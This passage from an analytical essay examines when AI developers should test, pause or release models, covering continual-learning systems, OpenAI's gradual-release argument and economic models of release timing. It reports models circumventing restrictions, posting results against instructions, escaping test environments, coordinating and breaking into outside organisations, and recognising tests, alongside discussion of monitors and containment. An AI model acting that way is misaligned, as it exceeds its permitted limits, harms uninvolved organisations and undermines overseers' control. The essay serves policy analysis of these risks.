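Knowledge therefore loses value only as capability grows, and the constant *d* sets how quickly. If *d* is ln 2, half of what the developer knows about the weakest model in the scenario still applies to the strongest.

The developer can pause once to concentrate on safety research. An early pause protects more of the later development, but what the developer learns has longer to go out of date. A later pause may also teach more, because stronger models can help with the research. Gan shows that waiting is better only if

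extra risk removed after the later date > protection forgone before it + extra risk during the pause

Suppose development carries 20 units of risk before a certain date and 100 units after it. Pausing now would remove 10 units of the earlier risk and 40 of the later risk. Pausing at that date would remove 60 units of the later risk and none of the earlier risk. Waiting would therefore remove 10 more units in total, so it is better if pausing with the stronger model adds less than 10 units of risk.

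Gan also works through a scenario, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If knowledge keeps all its value, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, where it lowers that chance by 60 percentage points. The beginning is still the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end.

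If half the knowledge is lost along the way and research does not become more productive, the best time to start moves to about month two, but waiting gains almost nothing. A substantial delay helps only if half the knowledge is lost and research also becomes more productive. The best time to start is then after about nine months, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. In this scenario, the fact that knowledge may go out of date is therefore a weak reason to postpone learning, though it makes learning less valuable whenever the learning takes place.

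These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how quickly safety knowledge loses its value. Usage records may also lose value differently, because a small software update can invalidate part of a record without making the model more capable.

### Systems that learn while in use

The methods above assume that a system stays the same between updates. Developers have usually frozen a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before testing and releasing it. A system that keeps changing its weights as people use it has no fixed version to test.

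The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how tests of a system that learns during deployment would go out of date, even if nobody attacked the system. A programming assistant might learn about hacking from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less often. Or it might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

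Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses at release, and the rate then rises by 10% a week. After six months it is about 12 in 10,000. The average over the whole period is about 4 in 10,000, so even an accurate usage record would understate the current rate by a factor of nearly three. Data from the last week alone would give a more current figure, but would include far fewer uses in which a rare harm could appear.

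Small doubts about each change also add up. A developer might be 99% confident that each week's learning does no harm. If the weeks are independent, the chance that none of the first 22 made the system worse is only 80%. At that level of confidence, the old record in the self-driving example did little to reduce the new testing needed. The problem is worse if the system learns separately from each customer, because every customer has a different version.

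Testing continuously would help, but if the system also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it afterwards, as long as the copy behaves like the original. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state before someone must retest it. It also proposes logging what the system learns and separating the parts that learn from those that keep it safe. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. A limit on change needs a measure that reflects how dangerous the change is, since a small adjustment to the weights might remove a refusal, while a large one might only teach the assistant a new programming language.

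In January 2026 the initiative thought that leading models were still some way from learning like this at scale. Many assistants already store notes about their users, which change what the model reads but not its weights. A developer can delete a harmful note far more easily than remove a harmful habit from the weights. But notes can affect behaviour, so a test that starts without any may not reliably show how the assistant will behave for someone who has used it for a year.

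## Harm suffered while learning, and releases that cannot be undone

Collecting a new record of a system's use after a major change puts people at risk again. OpenAI argues that releasing systems gradually is still safer, because it reveals problems while they are small enough to fix.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. The only way to prepare for such a jump would have been to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

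The argument depends on four premises, though OpenAI doesn't list them this way: some harms appear only in use, early failures are smaller than later ones, people notice the failures, and the developer can correct them in time. If any of these is false for a particular harm, releasing the system is a poor way to learn about that harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers evidence that some harms appear only in use. It reports that OpenAI let a limited number of staff work with a model built to run unsupervised for very long periods, and that the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a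 whole session rather than judging each action separately, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

That conclusion is plausible, but the episode supports it less strongly than OpenAI suggests. One of its two main examples happened during an internal evaluation, so a test with long enough tasks could expose the problem. The users were also OpenAI's own employees, and a developer can learn from its staff without releasing a system to the public. The premise is more convincing for harms that depend on the public, such as the effects of mass adoption or the methods criminals invent.

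The claim that early failures are smaller assumes that capabilities grow steadily. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and in July 2026 a failure surprised the company. Agents running on its models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had discovered one another and coordinated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said it made him feel that the company was "in a different league now", according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

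Supporters of gradual release can reply that the damage was limited and OpenAI learned a great deal from it, as the premise predicts. But people would have observed the same thing if a far worse failure were a year away, so this is very weak evidence about how bad the next failure will be. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Sam Altman* reports that Amodei fears a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He may be wrong, but after a failure of that size there might be no chance to apply the lesson.

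Starting with a small release doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses, with no earlier warning signs. A trial with a million uses a day for 20 days has a 98% chance of ending without one. If the developer then releases the system to everyone, at 100 million uses a day, it should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

OpenAI makes an exception for such cases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to preparing in advance for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. According to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Altman similarly thinks the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits of AI, but not truly catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control.

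It is hard to know in advance which systems belong on the far side of that line. If some harms appear only in use, a developer can't be sure that its list includes all the catastrophic ones. The first premise therefore makes the exception less reliable, and the exception is the main protection when the second premise fails.

People also have to notice the failures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. According to Dnews, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations, and that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes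 of data to establish the full extent. If that is right, many failures had happened before OpenAI knew how many there were.

OpenAI's monitoring has since improved. When it replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, the first alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favoured the new system, because OpenAI had built it after studying that incident. A new case in September is better evidence. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both cases concern OpenAI's own computers, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warns that harms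 to the public may be much harder to connect with an AI system.

Finally, the developer must be able and willing to correct a failure. OpenAI can now stop a model's further output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but this doesn't reverse actions the model has already taken. Competition may also make a developer reluctant to give the order. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Competition doesn't always prevent a developer from stopping, since OpenAI halted work in September even though it says this did real harm to its competitive position.

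### Harm before and after the alarm

A gradual release limits harm partly by starting with few users. How much this helps depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose a developer will investigate a problem once it has 20 reports, and people report one harm in ten. The alarm then comes after about 200 harms, whether the system has a thousand users or a hundred million. In general,

total harm ≈ reports needed / detection rate + harms per day × days from alarm to correction

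The size of the release affects only the second part. Suppose the system causes one harm in 100,000 uses, and the developer needs three days to correct it:

| | Full release, 100 million uses a day | Small release, 1 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Time until the alarm | About 5 hours | About 20 days |
| Harms before the alarm | About 200 | About 200 |
| Harms between alarm and correction | 3,000 | 30 |
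| Total | About 3,200 | About 230 |

The small release prevents almost 3,000 harms, all of which would have occurred after the alarm. But the developer learns about the problem 20 days later, and everyone who would have benefited from the system has to wait.

For the small release, most of the remaining harm comes before the alarm, so better detection helps most. If people reported half the harms instead of a tenth, the alarm would come after about 40 harms, and the total would fall from 230 to about 70. For the full release, the same improvement would prevent only 160 of 3,200 harms, while correcting the fault in one day instead of three would prevent 2,000. Triggering the alarm after fewer reports would help both releases but cause more false alarms, because people also report problems that the system didn't cause.

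Correction times vary a lot. OpenAI took about two days to withdraw its sycophantic update after seeing that something was wrong. Waymo corrected its last car eight weeks after the first school bus violation it knew of.

A small release prevents little harm if it ends too early. After ten days, the release in the example would have produced about ten reports, and the chance of reaching 20 would be less than 1 in 200. If the developer took this for a good result and released the system to everyone, the alarm would come within hours, but the 3,000 harms during the correction would still happen.

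The example also assumes that each harm is visible at once. If a harm takes 60 days to appear, the full release will have caused 60,000 harms by the time the first one is visible, and the small release 600. For slow harms such as emotional dependence, starting small therefore prevents much more harm before the developer notices the problem, but the developer has to keep the release small for at least those 60 days.

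### How far a developer can undo a release

In the example so far, correction ends the harm. This happens only if the release is reversible, meaning that the developer can withdraw it and its harms then stop. Reversibility is a matter of degree. The next section explains its formal role in deciding when to release.

A model that runs only on the developer's own computers is the easiest to withdraw. Solaiman notes that the developer can revoke access, track what users do and limit how many requests they make. Even then, withdrawing the model only stops new harms and does not undo earlier ones, such as money someone lost by following its advice.

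Outputs can outlast the model that produced them. During the internal evaluation at OpenAI, the model found a faster way to train small language models. It had been told to post the results only on an internal channel, but it got past its environment's restrictions and posted them on a public project page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating. The copied idea was harmless, and the people who used it presumably benefited. If the model had published a working cyberattack, closing the post would not have kept others from copying that either.

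A developer can still switch off a model that users have come to depend on, but doing so may itself cause harm. A clinic might have rebuilt its appointment system around the model, for instance, or a lonely person might talk to it every evening. If switching the model off would hurt 500 such people and leaving it on for another week would hurt 200 others, the developer may reasonably withdraw it slowly, though harm continues during the withdrawal. Because dependence grows with time and adoption, a release that was easy to undo in its first week may be hard to undo after a year.

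Releasing a model's weights openly is nearly irreversible, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. They can also more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer has trouble tracking misuse, so it loses much of the deployment experience that was supposed to justify the release. But open weights allow more thorough external research, which Solaiman counts as a major advantage of openness. She also notes that large models need hardware most people don't have, which limits the number of users but matters less for a well-funded attacker.

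A few remaining copies can undo most of the benefit of a quick correction. In the example, the full release caused 1,000 harms a day. If copied weights kept 5% of that use going after the withdrawal, they would cause 50 harms a day, or about 18,000 a year. That is six times the harm done during the three-day correction.

A release can also become irreversible without the developer choosing it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so much of that research could not have been done while Stability AI still controlled access. Restricting downloads to approved people is also unreliable, because any of them can pass the files on.

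OpenAI accepts that when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer must consider how a malicious person could modify the model. For systems whose risks might exceed their benefits, OpenAI suggests in its 2025 statement limiting access to trusted users or constrained settings, or releasing things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. For example, a developer could publish a drug molecule that a model designed and keep the model private. This shares some of the benefit while keeping control of the model, but the developer learns little about how the model behaves when other people use it.

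### When tests reach real organisations

Testing turned out to be a source of risk in 2026, though comparisons of testing with release usually assume that a test puts nobody at risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) had noted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that measures for managing risk can sometimes create risk themselves.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case. The agents were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they broke into an organisation that had no part in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the test put outsiders in more danger than the same agents would have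 with those safeguards in place. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, because they want to know what a model can do without them, but doing so also removes a protection for everyone else.

Other developers and testers have had similar problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* puts the number of companies involved at three. AISI and two of OpenAI's outside partners have also had incidents in their tests, so changing the tester does not guarantee containment. We can't calculate an incident rate from these cases because nobody has published how many comparable tests stayed within their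 limits.

OpenAI responded by immediately pausing research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

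The pauses made evidence from tests harder to get, because nobody learns anything from an evaluation while it is on hold. Containing an evaluation also takes continuing work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also concluded that frontier training should happen without live internet access. That protects outsiders but makes training less like real use, where an agent may spend most of its time online. Testers can simulate the internet, as AISI did, but a model may detect the simulation.

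Incidents can also make later tests safer. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It included tempting targets outside the assigned task, but no real organisation to attack. Without the product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another test with no real victims, AISI found that Astra attacked simulated outsiders more often than its predecessors did, which is a reason not to generalise from OpenAI's result.

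Testing is still generally less dangerous than release, despite these incidents. For example, testing whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice exposes nobody to harm if only the testers read the answers. But testing agents that can act on other people's computers could cause as many incidents as a trial release. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without safeguards and one in 5,000 reaches a real organisation, causing two incidents. If the finished product, with its safeguards, caused one such incident in 10 million uses, a trial release with a million uses a day would take 20 days to cause two. Nobody knows the real rates, but a developer comparing the two options should estimate both instead of assuming the test will cause no incidents.

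Withholding a dangerous model from release also no longer guarantees that outsiders are safe, because continuing to train and test it still exposes them to some of the risk. They may get none of the benefits during the delay, and unlike users, they have not chosen to deal with the system.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI has kept its commitment to gradual release, but it now asks for evidence of safety much earlier. In 2025 it said its staged release of GPT-2 came from its old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. That release may have been closer to its later approach than that would imply. Solaiman reports that OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and did research with outside partners during that time.

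OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already accounted for danger before release. A model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it.

In its 20 July 2026 account of the long-running model, OpenAI still concluded that limited use finds problems that tests miss. By August it was emphasising the dangers of its own research. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August it wrote that the risks of developing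 and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. According to Mint, Altman has called the Hugging Face incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy.

Even under the stricter approach, OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI judged that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and it planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. The Critical rating led to more protection and a delay of some weeks, and most users got the model in a restricted form.

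Later that month OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before its public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

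Altman still defends learning from release. On 18 November he described the summer's incidents as lessons and argued that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). The incidents are an awkward example because, although both OpenAI and Hugging Face learned from them, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and the contact with reality came from a test that was supposed to prevent such contact.

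In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI goes further than its earlier statements. It proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could be relaxed as confidence in safety methods grows. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Developers would then have to show in advance that they could notice failures, an ability that the 2025 argument for gradual release largely assumed.

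## Whether learning is a reason to release sooner or later

OpenAI's November proposal would make developers wait at each capability threshold until they had enough evidence to continue. Waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. A 2023 open letter assumed that it would, and called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols. Economists have since studied when the prospect of learning about harm favors waiting and when it favors releasing sooner.

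Two papers reach different answers mainly because they assume different ways of learning. People can learn in the lab while they wait to adopt a technology, but if they learn by doing, they learn nothing during a pause. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume lab learning and recommend gradual adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) replies that a faster release is often better when people learn by doing.

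### A model with two periods

In Gans's model, a planner acting for society as a whole decides what share *x* of potential use to allow in a first period, then decides again for a second. Full use for one period brings a benefit *b*. With probability µ the system is harmful, in which case full use also does damage *d*. Because *d* is larger than *b*, the planner would never knowingly keep a harmful system in use. She values the second period slightly less than the first, by a discount factor δ.

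A harmful system may set off an alarm between the two periods. Under learning by doing, the chance that it does equals *x*, the share of users who receive the system, so releasing it to half of all users gives a 50% chance of an alarm. Under lab learning, the chance is a fixed number λ, however widely the planner releases the system. A safe system never sets off an alarm, so if there is no alarm, the system is more likely to be safe.

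Without any learning, releasing to a share *x* now and to everyone later is worth (*x* + δ)(*b* − µ*d*). An alarm improves on this because the planner can cancel the second period's harmful use and save *d* − *b*. If the release is reversible, she can cancel all of it. If it is irreversible, she can cancel only the share 1 − *x* that she has not yet released. Therefore

value = (*x* + δ)(*b* − µ*d*) + δµ(*d* − *b*) × chance of an alarm × share she can still cancel

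This assumes she releases to everyone if no alarm comes. If she would not do so even then, her best choice is not to release at all, which is worth zero.

The table gives the product of the last two factors in each case, with Gans's conclusion about how learning changes the first release. An optimist here is a planner who would release the system even if she could learn nothing, because *b* is greater than µ*d*, and a pessimist is one who would not.

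| | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | *x*: release sooner | *x*(1 − *x*): an optimist releases less at first, a pessimist may release more |
| Lab learning | λ: no change | λ(1 − *x*): an optimist waits, a pessimist does not change |

If the planner learns by doing and a release is irreversible, she learns only from users who already have the system, but can apply the lesson only to those who don't. Learning is therefore worth most when she releases to half the users, and nothing when she releases to nobody or to everyone.

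Gans says that learning speeds up release whenever it makes a slightly larger first release more attractive. When the release is reversible, an optimist already releases to everyone, so learning changes the decision only for a pessimist, and only if she isn't too pessimistic.

### When the release is reversible

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without learning, the planner would release the system only if the probability of harm were below 25%.

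At a probability of 30%, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But she also learns from a full release whether the system is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and she can keep the benefit in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. Immediate full release is therefore worth 0.43, and she should accept the first-period loss to find out whether the system is harmful. A half release would be worth only about 0.13, because in this model it has half the chance of exposing a harmful system.

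She should release immediately as long as

*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b* > 0, or µ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

In the example, the limit is about 39%, so learning by doing makes release worthwhile when the probability of harm is between 25% and about 39%.

The January 2024 draft prints *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. At that probability, the draft's formula for the value of release gives a loss of 1.1, so the printed limit must be wrong. The general argument still holds after the correction. In the journal version, which has the same title, Gans (2025) reaches the same broad conclusion that learning by doing favours acceleration, especially when adoption is reversible.

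Gans compares each kind of learning with no learning. A developer more often has to choose between releasing now to learn from use and testing first, then releasing in the second period if the test finds nothing. In the example, testing first is worth −0.18 + 0.81λ, where λ is the share of harmful systems the test catches. If the test catches 80% of them, testing first is worth 0.47, slightly more than the 0.43 from immediate release. If it catches only 50%, testing first is worth 0.23. The two options are equally good when the test catches about 75%.

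This break-even point depends on how worried the planner is. Waiting is better when

share of harmful systems the test misses < (µ*d* − *b*) / (δµ(*d* − *b*))

If the probability of harm is 26%, the test has to catch 94% of harmful systems to justify the delay, because the expected loss from immediate release is close to zero. At 35%, catching 58% is enough. An optimist shouldn't delay a reversible release even for a perfect test, because she can run the test while people use the system and withdraw the system if the test finds a problem.

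### When the release is irreversible

If the planner cannot withdraw what she has released, an alarm comes too late to change anything. At a 20% probability of harm, a full release is then worth (1 + 0.9) × 0.2 = 0.38, whereas a reversible release would be worth 0.92. Gans studies these two extremes, although reversibility is a matter of degree, as the previous section explained.

She can do better by holding part of the release back. The best first release is

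*x* = ½ + (*b* − µ*d*) / (2δµ(*d* − *b*))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, she should release to about 69% of users, which is worth 0.43. Below a 15% probability of harm, she should release to everyone at once, because the benefits she would forgo by holding back outweigh what she could save.

Testing first is much more attractive here. It is worth 0.61 if the test catches 80% of harmful systems and 0.45 if it catches 50%, and it breaks even at about 47%. An imperfect test may well justify delaying an irreversible release even if it would not justify delaying a reversible one.

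Gans also finds that a pessimist may start an irreversible release in order to learn. This is correct, but in the example it holds only for a narrow range of probabilities of harm. Just above 25%, she should release to almost half the users. At about 28.6%, her best partial release, to 41% of users, is worth no more than never releasing, and above that she should not release at all. The January 2024 draft puts the limit at 33% because it doesn't compare a partial release with never releasing. Its formula for the best release also doesn't follow from its objective. For the planner in the earlier example, the formula gives a release to 94% of users instead of 69%.

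### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study a whole economy over many years. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

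A sector should switch when

gain from switching this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost by being stuck

The right-hand side differs between sectors because a disaster would damage some more than others. Sectors that would suffer little damage should therefore switch first, and those that would suffer the most should wait until a disaster seems very unlikely.

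In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If it does, it takes 20 years on average, half the sectors that have switched are stuck, and the damage in each is one to five times what it produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new one:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Share of sectors using the new technology, if it improves by 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
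|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Part of this slowness comes from the example's assumption that the two technologies are equally good in the first year, which has nothing to do with learning. Switching gains nothing at first, and the paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years at the lower growth rate. If the new technology began 25% better, the first sectors would switch almost at once, though the last would still wait about 34 years. The precise dates are therefore a poor guide to AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the values of these quantities are very uncertain.

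The table also contains their most surprising result, that a technology which improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster improvement also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now hardly reduces it. The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), shows that the result disappears if damage stays fixed as the technology improves. The assumption that damage grows seems reasonable for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can attack better-defended targets. It is less convincing for harms caused by a model's mistakes, such as inventing the dose of a medicine, because a better model should make fewer mistakes.

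All this assumes that people learn at the same speed whether the whole economy uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Adoption in their model is gradual, but no sector adopts the technology to learn about it, because its experience would teach nobody anything. They acknowledge that in reality early adoption may help people learn, or may increase the risk, and they leave the study of such experiments to later work.

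### The value of keeping options open

Environmental economists had worked on the same problem decades earlier. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that the prospect of better information is an extra reason to delay a development that can't be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam, even for someone indifferent to risk. In 1987, Fisher and Michael Hanemann considered information that comes from the development itself. In that case, learning can be a reason to develop a little, because no one would get the information by leaving the valley untouched.

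Gans's model makes it possible to put a number on the option. In the irreversible example with a test that catches 80% of harmful systems, waiting costs the planner 0.2, the net benefit she expects from the first period. In return she can cancel the release if the test finds harm, which is worth

δµλ(*d* − *b*) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 ≈ 0.43

The gain of about 0.23 is the difference between testing first (0.61) and releasing to everyone at once (0.38). If the planner could learn only from use, waiting would lose her the same 0.2 and bring no benefit.

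The two ways of learning also have a precedent in financial regulation. In 2014, Matthew Spitzer and Eric Talley distinguished "analytical learning" from "field experimentation". Gans compares these to lab learning and learning by doing. Spitzer and Talley asked how regulators judge a new rule when an old one is already in force, and why courts and regulators might prefer different ways of learning.

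Being able to withdraw a technology is of little use if nothing can replace it. In Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), society chooses between two designs of a technology, either of which may be harmful, and learns about each only by using it. If every sector adopts the first design and no harm appears, people know that it is safe but have learned nothing about the second. If harm does appear, the second design may be too far behind to replace the first. Gans's example is the light-water nuclear reactor. Companies adopted it for civilian power because the US navy had developed it for submarines, and other designs that might have been safer fell behind.

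Funding research on the weaker design keeps it available as a replacement. But Gans finds that putting more research into the leading design can sometimes be better, so that its benefits exceed its damage even if it turns out to be harmful. This gives people a reason to keep using a system they know to be harmful, and it makes sense only when the damage is modest compared with the benefits that further research could add.

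Investment in reducing damage works in a similar way. Suppose better defences against cyberattacks reduce the damage in the reversible example from 4 to 3. Immediate release at a 30% probability of harm is then worth 0.73 instead of 0.43. The part that comes from learning falls from 0.81 to 0.54, because there is less damage to avoid. A society that is well prepared for a harm therefore has less need to find out quickly whether it is real.

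### Which harms a test can reveal

Whether lab learning or learning by doing is the better description depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works well when the laboratory process resembles the real one, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

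Gans describes two ways a test of such harms could mislead. A new social media algorithm might be harmless at first but change people's behaviour for the worse once everyone uses it, so the test would miss the harm. Or a test might delay a useful system because it shows that AI demotivates students and makes their work harder to assess, even though they would benefit from personal tuition over a longer period.

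Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits other harms much better. AISI used simulations to learn a great deal about GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer networks, without anyone having to adopt the model. OpenAI could also have found the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update with a suitable test. Gans was writing about harms like those of earlier information technologies, and his argument doesn't show that a pause would be useless for studying dangerous capabilities.

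One system can cause both kinds of harm. For a chatbot that might help hackers and might also make its users lonely, λ could be 0.9 for hacking and close to zero for loneliness. The developer then has a reason to delay release until it has the results of the hacking tests, but no reason to wait longer unless someone finds a way to study loneliness without releasing the chatbot.

### What use reveals

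Gans assumes that a full release is certain to expose a harmful system within one period. He notes that his argument needs less than this, since a pessimist only has to learn enough to continue with confidence if no alarm comes. But the comparison with testing depends heavily on that certainty. If a full release exposes only 80% of harmful systems, immediate release in the reversible example is worth 0.27 instead of 0.43, and a test that catches more than about 55% of them justifies waiting. If a full release exposes fewer than 47%, never releasing the system is better than releasing it now.

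Detection is often that low for slow harms such as emotional dependence. The planner will then probably get no warning, but will enter the second period almost as uncertain as before. Whether the system is released or held back, people will learn about such harms only if someone sets out to measure them.

The length of the periods also matters. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the second period nearly as important as the first. If the first period is one month and the lesson guides the next nine, without discounting, immediate release at a 30% probability of harm is worth −0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.1, while waiting for the test that catches 80% is worth about 4.7. The test would have to catch about 97.5% to be as good as immediate release. When a lesson will be useful for a long time, getting the right answer matters more than avoiding a month of harm. This favours release only if a month of full use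 gives a better answer than the test. That is less likely the shorter the first period is compared with the time the harm takes to appear.

### False alarms

The model leaves out false alarms, which occur in practice because users report problems the system did not cause and tests flag harmless answers. Each false alarm makes the planner withdraw a safe system and lose its second-period benefit. In the reversible example with a 30% probability of harm, a false alarm rate of 10% lowers the expected benefit by 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.06.

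That loss is small, but the advantage of testing first was smaller. If the test catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones as harmful, waiting is worth about 0.41, less than the 0.43 from immediate release if use produces no false alarms. Testing loses its advantage once it flags more than about 6% of safe systems. Use can also produce false alarms, so the comparison depends on whether testing or use produces more of them.

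### Very large damage

Learning by doing always exposes people to damage if the system is harmful, because the planner can't respond until after the first period. The larger the damage, the smaller the probability of harm she can accept. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit for a reversible release falls from 39% to about 0.19%, compared with 0.1% without learning.

In fact, learning by doing can never quite double the acceptable probability of harm in this example, however large the damage. The ratio between the two limits is

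(1 + δ)*d* / (*d* + δ*b*)

which is always less than 1 + δ, or 1.9. Gans's argument for faster release is therefore useful to someone who is close to releasing anyway. It can't persuade someone who thinks the risk is ten times too high, unless the lesson will remain useful for much longer than the first period.

Gans also assumes that planners know how large the damage would be, which they rarely do. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small. Neither model deals properly with human extinction, which leaves no later period in which to use the lesson if the first warning is the catastrophe itself. Gans excludes extinction from his main concern. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are indifferent to risk, but note that other economists' conclusions about existential risk depend heavily on how risk-averse people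 are.

### When more than one party decides

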